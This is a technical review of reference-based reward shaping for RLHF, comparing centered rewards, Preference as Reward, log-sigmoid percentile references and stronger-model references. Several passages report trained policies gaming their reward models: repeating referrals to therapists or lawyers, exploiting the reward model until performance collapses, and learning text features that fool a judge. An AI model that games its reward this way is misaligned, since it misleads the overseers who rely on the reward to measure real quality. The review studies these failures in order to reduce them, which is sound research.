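But each of the first three columns rests on about 100 prompts. This gives a net win rate a standard error of almost 9 points, so the difference between three and five samples on helpfulness means little, and even the difference between one and five is uncertain. The paper also has reporting errors. For summaries with one and three samples, the underlying percentages show more losses than wins if we read them in the same order as the other rows. Elsewhere, the paper gives the helpfulness result for five samples as +23.0, with percentages identical to those for a different comparison, so that figure may be a copying error. The size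 of the effect is also unclear from automatic judges. UltraRM preferred the five-sample model to PPO in 54% of cases, while PairRM, another reward model trained on the same dataset, preferred it in 77%.

A further difficulty is a rescaling step. Centered rewards were smaller than raw ones, so Shen and colleagues multiplied them by

λ = running average of raw rewards / running average of centered rewards.

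Multiplying the centered rewards by λ also makes them λ times as important relative to the KL penalty. If the raw rewards average 4 and the centered rewards average 1, λ is 4, and Shen and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.05 has the effect of 0.0125. Multiplying by λ also makes the rewards depend again on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, which centering had removed. In this example, adding 4 to every reward model score would double λ without changing any predicted preference. At the start of training, when centered rewards average about zero, λ can be very large or negative. Shen and colleagues don't test the method without λ or compare it with PPO under a weaker KL penalty, so part of the gain over PPO may come from the weaker penalty.

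They also argue that a contrastive reward reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their analysis, rewards are 0 or 1, and the reward model wrongly gives a bad response a 1 with probability c₀ and a good response a 0 with probability c₁. The average centered reward then contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, which shrinks as the errors become more common. But the average raw reward of a good response already exceeds that of a bad one by 1 − c₀ − c₁. Unreliable prompts therefore have less influence even without a reference, and subtracting the same number from both responses doesn't reduce it further.

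The more plausible benefit is lower noise. Shen and colleagues found that contrastive rewards helped most on prompts where the SFT model scored poorly. With raw rewards and an imperfect critic, PPO may lower the probability of almost every response to such a prompt, good or bad, until the critic learns to predict the low scores.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues call their centered sigmoid Preference as Reward, or PAR. In the 2026 revision of their paper, the score is

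(1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m)),

where the M references are fresh SFT samples. They average after the sigmoid, so the score is the win rate that the reward model predicts for the output against those samples. By default they use ten references.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, and another language model compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's on 256 test prompts. Centered curves beat uncentered ones in this experiment. They also varied the number of references from one to ten. The reward and the win rate each followed nearly the same course whatever the number, so one reference did about as well as ten.

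They also compared PAR with the raw reward on a second dataset, using four base models and three training algorithms. The numbers below are win rates against the SFT model.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw reward declined after about 10,000 steps, PAR kept improving | Raw 0.40, PAR about 0.74 | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to zero, PAR stable | Raw fell to zero, PAR improved modestly | Slight late decline in both |
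| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw collapsed, PAR stayed above 0.6 | Both stable | Raw 0.52, PAR about 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved gradually | Both stable, with little gain | Raw 0.84, PAR 0.81 |

PAR mostly prevented collapses. Where the raw reward was stable, PAR made little difference, and with Qwen under GRPO it finished slightly behind the raw reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

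The comparison in the table can't show how much the reference contributed, because the raw reward has neither a reference nor a sigmoid. The evidence for the reference comes from the centered and uncentered curves in the Gemma2-2B experiment. The automatic judging seems sound. Two of the paper's authors rated 200 response pairs, and their ratings gave win rates of 70% and 71.5% for the policy, compared with 68.5% from the automatic judge.

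### Why the two studies disagree about sample count

Shen and colleagues found that a single sample helped little on two of their three tasks, while Fu and colleagues found that one was enough. This is probably because the two methods use the reference differently. When a method only subtracts the reference's reward, the reference can help only by reducing noise, and a noisy reference defeats that purpose. When a method uses a sigmoid, the reference also has to shift the outputs' rewards onto the steep part of the curve. A rough estimate is enough for that, especially if the raw rewards are far from zero, where the curve is nearly flat.

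The sigmoid keeps scores between 0 and 1, so an unusual reference can't produce an extreme score. This probably helps the critic, but it doesn't improve the ratio of noise to signal. When a method subtracts the reward of one sample, the reference contributes as much variance as the output's own quality. With a sigmoid, if rewards are spread so widely that nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, the score has a variance of about 1/4. The output's quality accounts for 1/12, and the random choice of reference accounts for the other 1/6, twice as much.

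Storage is also unlikely to explain much. Shen and colleagues stored their references and Fu and colleagues didn't, but most prompts came up only once or twice in the PPO runs where Fu and colleagues compared reference counts. Sampling temperature might matter more. Shen and colleagues sampled Llama's outputs at a temperature of 1.2 and Fu and colleagues at 0.9, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. If the references were sampled at these temperatures too, Shen's would have varied more, and there would have been more noise for averaging to remove.

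A third experiment suggests that the answer also depends on which outputs are scored. The quantile method of Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre scores a response by the share of stored reference samples that it matches or beats. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed set of responses, so errors in the stored references don't cancel as they do in a policy gradient. Results improved steadily with more references when the responses came from the reference model, but one to three references were enough when they came from a stronger model. Most of the stronger model's responses beat nearly every reference, so additional references added little information.

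By the same logic, the number of references should matter most early in training, when the policy still writes like the SFT model, and less once the policy scores well above it. A comparison based on a whole run, or on its final checkpoint, could easily miss an early difference. Both studies also used small test sets, so either result would be compatible with a moderate benefit from extra samples.

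### Less noise without more samples

Instead of sampling, developers can use greedy decoding, which takes the SFT model's most likely next word at every step. The result is usually close to the model's most likely response, but isn't guaranteed to match it. Barring small numerical differences, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, so one generation per prompt removes the randomness of sampling.

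The greedy response may not have average quality. Let d(x) be the difference between its reward and the SFT model's average reward for the prompt. If d(x) is the same on every prompt, it is harmless in plain subtraction and shifts the sigmoid equally everywhere. If it varies between prompts with variance δ², then after we remove its constant part, the centered rewards have variance σ² + δ². A greedy reference is therefore less noisy than the average of k samples if δ² < σ²/k. It beats a single sample if its quality relative to the average varies less than ordinary samples do, which seems likely for short factual answers. On long creative prompts, greedy text can be dull or repetitive, so the reference reward may be too low where the responses differ most.

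Neither Shen and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested a greedy reference. A developer could check one with little compute by sampling 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and comparing their average reward with the reward of the greedy response to the same prompt.

*Leftover Lunch* (2023) also avoids sampling a reference for each training prompt. It adds a small network to the frozen starting model, trains it to predict that model's average reward from the prompt, and uses the prediction as the reference reward. This pools information across prompts, as Zeng's mixture does, but the prediction can be wrong in the same way on every prompt of a certain kind.

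### When the policy leaves the SFT model behind

An SFT reference stays fixed while the policy improves. If the reward is a sigmoid of the score relative to that reference, further improvement adds less and less reward as the outputs reach the flat part of the curve. Averaging more samples doesn't prevent this, because it makes the reference score less noisy but doesn't raise it.

Some saturation is useful. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted win rate matched the outside judge's verdicts at first but diverged from them above about 0.8. Beyond that point, a higher reward is weak evidence of a better response. But a predicted win rate of 0.8 against one reference corresponds to a centered reward of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores well after they become unreliable, although less than the raw reward would. In Fu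 and colleagues' runs, the policy was still good when the training reward began to level off, so they suggest stopping training at the plateau.

Subtraction alone doesn't saturate, but the SFT average becomes a worse baseline as the policy improves. If the policy's average is three standard deviations above the SFT model's on every prompt, the mean squared score is 11σ² with one reference sample and 10.2σ² with five. The policy's lead accounts for 9σ² in both cases, so extra reference samples hardly help. A critic or a batch average can remove a lead that is the same on every prompt, but the policy usually improves more on some prompts than on others.

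Developers can also update the reference during training. *PVPO* (2025), a method for training agents, subtracts the stored average reward of a fixed earlier policy and re-estimates that average at set intervals. Shen and colleagues propose using the policy from one round of training to generate references for the next. Either change restores the signal, but the policy then has to improve on a recent version of itself, and the scores no longer measure its improvement over the SFT model.

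## A chosen quantile of several samples

An average SFT response stops being a useful reference once the policy regularly beats it. Developers can set a higher reference from the start by using a high quantile of the SFT model's rewards, such as the 85th percentile, which the SFT model reaches on only 15% of its attempts at a prompt. Wang and colleagues use this percentile for helpfulness, together with the log-sigmoid, which they derive from a statement of what training should achieve.

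### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Call an output good if a person would prefer it to the reference response. People disagree, so each output has some probability of being good. The goal is a policy that writes what the SFT model would write, given that the output is good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is

π_target(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · P(good | x, y) / P(good | x).

We could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the SFT model, asking someone to compare each one with the reference, and keeping only those they prefer.

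To control how strongly training favors good outputs, Wang and colleagues raise the probability to the power 1/β:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

For any reward u, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) exp(u(x, y)/β). The two distributions match if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the output beats the reference with probability σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), so

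u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

If 1/β is a whole number n, raising the probability to the power n gives the chance that the output wins n independent comparisons in a row. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used values of β between about 0.02 and 0.14, which correspond to 7 to 49 wins in a row. Requiring a single win would barely change the policy. If the SFT model beats the reference 20% of the time, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of at most log 5 ≈ 1.6 from the SFT model, while some of their trained policies reached about 14.

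The logarithm follows from the goal, but other goals are also reasonable. A developer who wants the highest average win rate against the reference should train on the win probability itself, as PAR does with its sigmoid. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of winning on every prompt, while another has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 1% chance on the rest. Both have an average win rate of 50%, but their average log-sigmoid rewards are −0.69 and −2.31. The log-sigmoid therefore favors a policy that avoids terrible answers, even if it writes fewer excellent ones.

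### Small improvements to good answers

Wang and colleagues illustrate the shaping with two outputs that have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. Their raw rewards are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference's. With β = 1, training on the raw reward makes the second output about 10 times as likely relative to the first as it was under the SFT model. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the factors to about ten billion for the raw reward and 1.1 for the log-sigmoid. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two outputs, and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably either.

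Below the reference, the two rewards behave almost identically. For two outputs with a 10% and a 1% chance of winning, the factors at β = 1 are 11 for the raw reward and 10 for the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid therefore keeps nearly the full incentive to improve bad answers.

### How high the reference should be

Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference that is good, that the policy can plausibly match, and that falls in the range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. They found that the 85th percentile of the SFT model's rewards is a good default.

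To see how the choice of percentile affects the reward, suppose the SFT model's rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The last two columns give the increase in the log-sigmoid reward per point of raw reward for an average SFT response and for a response 4 points better.

| Reference percentile | Chance that an average SFT response wins | Increase per point, average response | Increase per point, 4 points better |
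|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 75th | 21% | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 85th | 11% | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 95th | 4% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

With the median as the reference, the incentive has almost disappeared by the time the policy is 4 points better than the SFT model's average. With the 95th percentile, a third of it remains, so the policy can improve further but also has more incentive to exploit errors in the reward model. The 85th percentile is a compromise, and the best choice depends on how far we can trust the reward model above the SFT model's usual range.

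The same percentile can be far above the average score on one prompt and close to it on another. If the scores of the SFT model's answers to a factual question have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 85th percentile is only 0.2 points above the average. An average response then has a 45% chance of winning, and the log-sigmoid behaves almost as it would with the median as the reference. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) avoids choosing a percentile by scoring each output by its full rank among SFT samples.

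### Stock refusals for harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used stock refusals as the reference for harmlessness. The reward model scores the refusal separately for each prompt, so the prompt offset still cancels. Developers don't need SFT samples for this, and the threshold is easy to interpret because a response counts as good if people would find it less harmful than a refusal.

This reference also limits a kind of reward hacking that Wang and colleagues observed. Policies trained on the raw harmlessness reward increasingly gave similar answers to different questions, often telling the user to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The shaped reward made this much less common. Once a response is clearly less harmful than a refusal, adding a referral increases the reward very little.

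But a refusal sets a standard only for harmlessness. A policy that refused every request would match the reference on every prompt and still be useless, so the KL penalty or a separate helpfulness reward has to prevent this.

### The main experiments

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which have 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons of dialogue responses. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and took prompts for PPO from the other half. The policy was PaLM 2-XXS, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred helpfulness responses. They trained on both the raw and the shaped reward, with eight KL weights for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, so that they could compare policies at the same distance from the SFT model.

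Two models judged the results. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored each policy's outputs, and an output won if its score beat the 85th percentile of SFT samples for helpfulness or the 95th for harmlessness. A medium-sized PaLM 2 model compared each output with a random SFT response. It judged each pair in both orders, with eight verdicts sampled per order, and the majority verdict counted.

The shaped reward did better at every KL distance with both evaluators. At the same KL distance, policies trained on it produced fewer outputs with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones, as expected from the derivation. They also made less use of lists, which policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward overused.

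The T5-XXL result is limited evidence because the evaluator learned from the same preference data as the reward model and may share some of its errors. For helpfulness, the threshold it used for a win was also the percentile that the shaped reward trained the policy to beat. Wang and colleagues report consistent results with other thresholds, and the PaLM 2 comparison doesn't depend on a percentile, so the advantage is probably real. But these experiments compare the shaped reward with the raw one and don't vary the training percentile. In the ablation, centering alone didn't help, so the gain came from combining the reference with the log-sigmoid.

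### Combining helpfulness and harmlessness

With several reward models, Wang and colleagues add the shaped rewards:

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x)).

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good in both respects.

For example, suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The sums of their raw rewards relative to the references are equal, because the second response's high harmlessness makes up for its low helpfulness. But the probabilities of being good on both are 81% and 45%, so at β = 1 the summed log-sigmoids favor the first response by a factor of 1.8.

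A higher reference also gives its property more weight in the total. If a response has probability pᵢ of beating reference i, another point of reward i raises the total by about 1 − pᵢ. Raising the helpfulness reference, for example, lowers pᵢ for helpfulness, so each additional point of helpfulness adds more to the total.

Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards each have a standard deviation of 2, and a response scores at the SFT median on both. The two properties count equally if both references are medians. Raising the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile makes another point of helpfulness worth 0.79 and another point of harmlessness worth 0.50, so helpfulness gets 61% of the total weight. If the policy then improves by 3 points on helpfulness alone, that share falls to 24%. A reference therefore shifts the emphasis to whichever property is lagging, which a fixed weight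 does not do.

Wang and colleagues first tried fixed weights on the raw rewards, then used the results to choose their references. When they sampled up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward, equal weights worked best, so they used the SFT median for both references. In PPO, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They used lower references than for helpfulness alone because early saturation is less likely when improving both properties at once, which is harder. They say further tuning might give better results.

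For the evaluation, a response had to beat the SFT median on both properties. The summed log-sigmoids did better than the best fixed weighting, both in PPO and when choosing among samples. The log-sigmoid preserves the order of samples under a single reward, so it can change which sample scores highest only when there are two rewards to combine. The gain in sampling must therefore come from how the method combines them. This gain also appeared where responses were still close to the SFT model's and there was little reward hacking to prevent.

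### Estimating the percentile

A high percentile is harder to estimate than an average because fewer samples fall near it. Let σ again be the standard deviation of the SFT model's rewards for one prompt. If the rewards are normally distributed and we have k samples, the standard errors are approximately

- σ/√k for the average;
- σ√(0.85 · 0.15/k)/0.233 for the 85th percentile of the samples, where 0.233 is the height of the standard normal density at that percentile;
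- σ√(1/k + 1.04²/(2k)) for the 85th percentile of a fitted normal distribution, which is 1.04 standard deviations above the average.

| Estimate | 64 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.13σ | 0.35σ |
| 85th percentile of the samples | 0.19σ | 0.54σ |
| 85th percentile of a normal fit | 0.16σ | 0.44σ |

The normal fit is more accurate than reading the percentile directly from the samples because it uses all of them. With 64 samples, it is about as accurate as a direct reading from almost 100. Its typical error puts the reference between the true 81st and 88th percentiles with 64 samples, and between the 72nd and 93rd with eight. Reading the percentile directly from eight samples is also awkward because none of them is likely to be close to it. On average, the highest is at the 89th percentile and the second highest is at the 78th.

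These errors matter less early in training than later. With a standard deviation of 2 and eight samples, the normal fit is typically off by about 0.9 points. For an average SFT response, the score rises by 0.89 per point of raw reward without this error, and by between 0.76 and 0.95 with it. Once the policy's outputs match the true percentile, the score rises by 0.50 per point without the error, and by between 0.29 and 0.71 with it.

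Wang and colleagues took 64 samples per prompt, but they didn't use each prompt's own estimate directly. They trained one model to predict the average reward from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. The reference reward is then

r_ref(x) = predicted average + s · predicted standard deviation,

where s is about 1.04 for the 85th percentile, 0.7 for the 75th and 0 for the median. This lets developers change the percentile without sampling again, and use prompts for which they have no samples.

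The predictors pool information from many prompts, which reduces sampling noise, but they can introduce a larger error. Unlike a sampled reference, a predicted one cancels only the part of the prompt offset that the predictor can infer from the prompt. The linear model of Hasanaliyev and colleagues left about half the variance between prompts unexplained. Larger predictors may do better, but any offset they miss moves a prompt's outputs to the wrong part of the log-sigmoid for the whole run.

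Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Half of the helpfulness data is about 22,000 prompts, so drawing 64 samples for each would produce 1.4 million responses. One of Wang and colleagues' PPO runs, with 20,000 steps and 32 responses per step, generates only 640,000. The sampling is easier to justify if developers reuse the samples for several runs, as Wang and colleagues did to compare KL weights.

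### When rewards aren't normal

The normal distribution is a common working assumption. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it to derive how far training can raise the true reward with a limited number of comparisons, and the resulting formula closely fits the paper's experiments. But the formula describes average gains, so it can fit well even if the assumption doesn't hold for individual prompts.

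*BEACON* (2025), which presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling responses, reports that rewards for a single prompt are often roughly normal, but it also gives examples of prompts where most rewards are high and a few are far lower. A few very low rewards can raise the estimated 85th percentile, because they increase the standard deviation more than they reduce the average. For example, the earlier SFT model scores 1 on nine answers out of ten and −9 on the tenth, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 3. A normal fit puts its 85th percentile at 3.1, but the true value is 1, which is also the model's highest score. The fitted reference would therefore fail Wang and colleagues' own test that the policy should be able to match it. A percentile read directly from the samples would avoid this problem.

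Rewards can also form two clusters. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes this pattern for all three reward models it examined, including one that scored 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. It suggests that this happens because training on comparisons pushes preferred and rejected responses apart. On mathematics problems, the clusters may also correspond to right and wrong answers.

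When scores form two clusters, even the true percentile can change sharply with the share of correct answers. Suppose correct answers score around 2 and wrong ones around −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. If the SFT model solves the problem 10% of the time, the 85th percentile is −1.2, a wrong answer's score. If it solves the problem 20% of the time, the percentile is 1.7, a correct answer's score. The estimate from a normal fit moves only from about −0.2 to 0.5, staying between the clusters. This estimate is inaccurate but arguably a better reference, because it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

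More flexible estimates seem to help somewhat. *AdaBoN* (2025), a paper on dividing a sampling budget between prompts, compares a normal fit with a kernel density estimate, which builds a smooth curve from the samples. On AlpacaEval prompts, the kernel estimate gave better results for 10 of 12 pairings of language model and reward model, mostly by a few percentage points. It's unclear whether this would also hold for training with a percentile reference.

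### The comparison with Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues included the log-sigmoid method in their main experiment, which used Gemma2-2B and prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. They tested the checkpoint after one epoch. For the log-sigmoid, they used the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference rewards. PAR used its default of ten ordinary SFT samples.

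DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses with the SFT model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates in the table are corrected for length because judges tend to favor longer responses. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Model | Win rate against SFT | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| PPO, raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| PPO, log-sigmoid with 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
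| PPO, PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented the complete collapse that occurred with the raw reward, which fits Wang and colleagues' results. But the resulting policy was no better than the SFT model on AlpacaEval and only slightly better on MT-Bench. PAR was clearly better on both.

This doesn't show that the 85th percentile is a bad reference, because the shaping function changed too. Unlike the sigmoid, the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. An output 20 points below the reference gets about −20 from the log-sigmoid and almost exactly 0 from the sigmoid, so the log-sigmoid makes the critic harder to train. A higher reference also delays saturation, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model.

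The strength of the KL penalty may matter even more. Fu and colleagues used the same coefficient, 0.005, for both methods. But early in training, another point of raw reward raises the log-sigmoid about six times as much as it raises PAR's reward if the SFT model's rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and about 3.5 times as much if the standard deviation is 1. The KL penalty was therefore several times weaker relative to the reward in the log-sigmoid run than in the PAR run. The coefficient was also a quarter of the smallest one that Wang and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid for helpfulness.

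Other results in the same paper support this explanation. A method that uses no reference response and only rescales the raw reward by its running minimum and maximum reached a win rate of 67.0%, close to PAR's. Dividing rewards by their range makes them smaller, which has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with the raw reward. The log-sigmoid might have done much better with a larger coefficient, although perhaps not as well as PAR.

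### Tests of different heights

No published experiment seems to vary the percentile while holding the log-sigmoid and the reward model fixed. To isolate the percentile's effect, developers would need to train with several percentiles, such as the 50th, 75th, 85th and 95th, and adjust β so that each policy ends up equally far from the SFT model. They would also need several runs at each percentile, because results can vary a lot between runs.

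A related experiment shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on helpfulness and harmlessness together. The harmlessness reward grew only logarithmically above a threshold that was the same for all prompts. They tried thresholds of −10, −1, 0 and 5, keeping their other settings at the values they preferred. A judge then compared each resulting model's helpfulness with that of a model trained on the plain sum of rewards. It favored the thresholded models in 55%, 62%, 52% and 17% of comparisons, respectively, counting ties as half.

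The threshold seems to matter a great deal, but the pattern isn't consistent. At a threshold of 5, either weakening or strengthening the penalty for low rewards raised the 17% to 57%. Another setting only added 1 to every harmlessness reward, which can't change the optimum, yet the judge favored the resulting model in 63% of comparisons. If two runs with the same objective can differ this much, single runs can't show which threshold is best.

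Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, compare quantiles directly, but on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1. They replaced the average reward of the policy's own group of responses with its 20th, 40th or 80th percentile. With the 80th, the policy's outputs became longer and more random, and accuracy stopped improving early. With the 20th, the outputs lost variety and accuracy improved little. The 40th worked best. On one competition benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% accuracy with it, compared with 39.7% with the group average.

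These percentiles don't carry over to the log-sigmoid. With rewards of 0 or 1, the 40th percentile is 0 if the policy solves a problem at most 60% of the time and 1 otherwise. As *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out for quantile baselines in general, the policy then learns only from correct answers on hard problems and only from wrong answers on easy ones. A reward model's scores vary continuously, so the baseline usually wouldn't jump between two extremes. Wu, Huang and colleagues also subtract the percentile without a nonlinear shaping function. In a plain gradient step with large groups, their choice of percentile would hardly affect the average update, so the differences they found probably come from noise and from the limits on update size. With the log-sigmoid, the choice of percentile changes the policy's training objective.

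## A stronger model's answer

A percentile reference can't be better than the SFT model's best samples, so a policy that improves a lot will beat it almost every time. An answer from a stronger model can be better than those samples, and developers need to generate it only once per prompt, before training.

A stronger model's answer stays useful as a reference for longer. Suppose wins follow the Bradley–Terry model, and comparisons stop being informative once the policy wins 90% of them. A policy that starts by winning half its comparisons reaches that point after improving by 2.2 points of reward, while one that starts at 10% has to improve by 4.4. But the second policy loses nine comparisons out of ten early in training, and if the reward records only wins and losses, it learns nothing from a group of eight losses.

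Some developers use references of this kind for tasks without a correct answer, such as creative writing. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes collecting answers for such tasks from MiniMax's own models and external ones. MiniMax then chose each prompt's reference with a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs entrants that have similar records. An output scores 1 if the judge finds it better than the reference, 0 if they are similar and −1 if it is worse.

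*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports on a small model trained with a simpler reward, which depends only on whether an output beats a reference answer. During this training stage, the model's score on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 66.6 to 73.8, while its programming score hardly changed. The stage also introduced a new judge, so the gain may not be due to the reference. Arena-Hard is also close to the training reward, since it scores models by comparing their answers with a fixed opponent's.

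### Few wins, little signal

If the policy beats the reference with probability p, the chance that all eight outputs in a group get the same result is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

Under GRPO, such a group contributes nothing to the update. The table's last column shows the average standard deviation of the rewards within a group, counting these groups as zero.

| Win rate | Groups with eight equal results | Average standard deviation |
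|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.46 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.12 |
| 2% | 85% | 0.05 |

The formula is symmetric, so a policy that wins 98% of the time wastes as many groups as one that wins 2%.

The standard deviation matters because it seems to predict how fast training raises the reward. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection models the reward under GRPO as rising at a rate proportional to the standard deviation within groups. It fitted the one unknown constant on a single run. Predictions made from the SFT model then correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. By this rule, the reward rises about one-ninth as fast at a 2% win rate as at 50%.

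Real prompts differ in difficulty, which raises the share of wasted groups. If the win rate is 10% on every prompt, 43% of groups are wasted. If it is 20% on half the prompts and zero on the rest, the average is still 10%, but 58% of groups are wasted.

The prompts that do provide a signal may also be the wrong ones. Suppose the stronger model's answer is flawed on a tenth of the prompts, and the policy wins half the time on those and 2% of the time on the rest. Going by the standard deviations in the table, about half of the training signal then comes from the flawed tenth. The policy therefore does much of its learning against answers that are no better than its own, even though the average reference is far better.

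A low win rate also makes the judge's mistakes more important. If the judge picks the wrong winner in 5% of comparisons, 95% of the recorded wins are genuine when the true win rate is 50%, but only 28% are when it is 2%. Random mistakes add noise that averages out over many updates. But if a feature of the text causes the mistakes, the policy learns to produce that feature, because it accounts for most of the recorded wins.

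Developers have several ways to get more signal from a hard reference:

- Larger groups help at moderate win rates. At 10%, groups of 32 reduce the wasted share from 43% to 3%. At 2%, even groups of 64 leave it at 27%.
- Ties help if they earn partial credit. With 10% wins, 20% ties and 70% losses, only 6% of groups of eight have equal results.
- Filtering removes prompts that are too hard or too easy. For programming, *Nanbeige4.1-3B* describes keeping only problems that the policy solved in one to five of eight attempts, and the same filter would work for wins over a reference.

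### Why a reward model loses less

Scoring with a reward model can preserve the differences between outputs even when the reference is much better than all of them. Suppose eight outputs have rewards between −1 and 1 and the stronger model's answer has a reward of 6. Subtracting 6 from each output's reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, whereas a win-or-lose reward gives all eight the same score.

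How high the reference scores starts to matter when the developer applies a shaping function. When the policy's responses score far below the reference, a sigmoid gives the policy little training signal under PPO, while a log-sigmoid keeps the signal but delays the protection against reward hacking.

A pairwise judge could in principle preserve the margins too, if developers trained on its probability of preferring the output instead of its verdict. In practice this seems to work badly. When Reflection tried using the judge's preference logits, they saturated, giving nearly the maximum reward to outputs that were only slightly better or no better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also find in *RRC* that these probabilities often become uninformative when the judge reasons in writing first, and they instead count wins over several answers from a reference policy.

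Reflection settled on five verdict levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, and mapped them to scores between 0 and 1. Two outputs that both lose to the reference can then get different scores if one loses by less.

### The references behind Beam

For helpfulness, Reflection gave each prompt one fixed reference answer written by another model, and set the difficulty by choosing which model. When the references were too easy, scores were already saturated at the start of training. With references from mid-sized models, scores took longer to saturate but had done so by the end of training. This is fairly direct evidence that a stronger reference delays saturation, which is its main attraction, though Reflection gives no win rates for the different choices.

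Reflection generated candidates with several models, went through them in a fixed order of priority, and kept the first one that passed checks for factual accuracy and for being up to date, rather than simply taking the strongest model's answer. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. Such checks also reduce the number of flawed references that a policy can beat too easily.

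*Writing-RL* always puts the policy's text second. Reflection instead fixed the order of the output and the reference for each prompt, so that position bias would affect every output in a group equally and cancel. This works as long as the bias shifts all the verdicts by the same amount. It can't do so near the ends of a five-level scale, where a bias towards the reference's position has the same effect as a stronger reference.

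Developers can improve the model before reinforcement learning instead of choosing a weaker reference. Improvements to Beam's supervised fine-tuning raised its implied win rate against a fixed comparison model from about 24% to 37%. With a win-or-lose reward and groups of eight, that increase would cut the share of wasted groups, in which every response gets the same reward, from 11% to under 3%.

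In human evaluations, Beam ended up with a 56% win rate over GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. But with the first version of the training recipe, performance peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. A reference that the policy seldom beats doesn't prevent reward hacking, and may encourage it if that is the easiest way to win.

### Writing-RL's comparison of references

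*Writing-RL* has the most direct comparison of references of different strength. It uses PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned for long-form writing. The judge, Qwen-Plus, scores an output 1 for a win over the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

*Writing-RL* collected candidate references from the starting model and four others: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A separate grading model scored all the candidates. *Writing-RL* then selected the prompts on which the best candidate beat the starting model's answer by the widest margin.

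The table shows scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. The "best available" setting uses the highest-rated candidate for each prompt.

| Reference during training | WritingBench | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | – |
| Starting model's own answer | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
| Best available | 82.51 | −1.20 |
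| Schedule from weakest to strongest | 87.23 | +3.52 |

Training against the best available answers left the model worse than before, which the paper attributes to sparse rewards early in training. The paper also argues that the starting model's own answers soon become too easy to beat, and that progress then stops. The table gives little support for this second claim, because training against the starting model's own answers produced almost the same gain as training against those from Qwen-Plus. The difference of 0.18 is within the noise of the evaluation.

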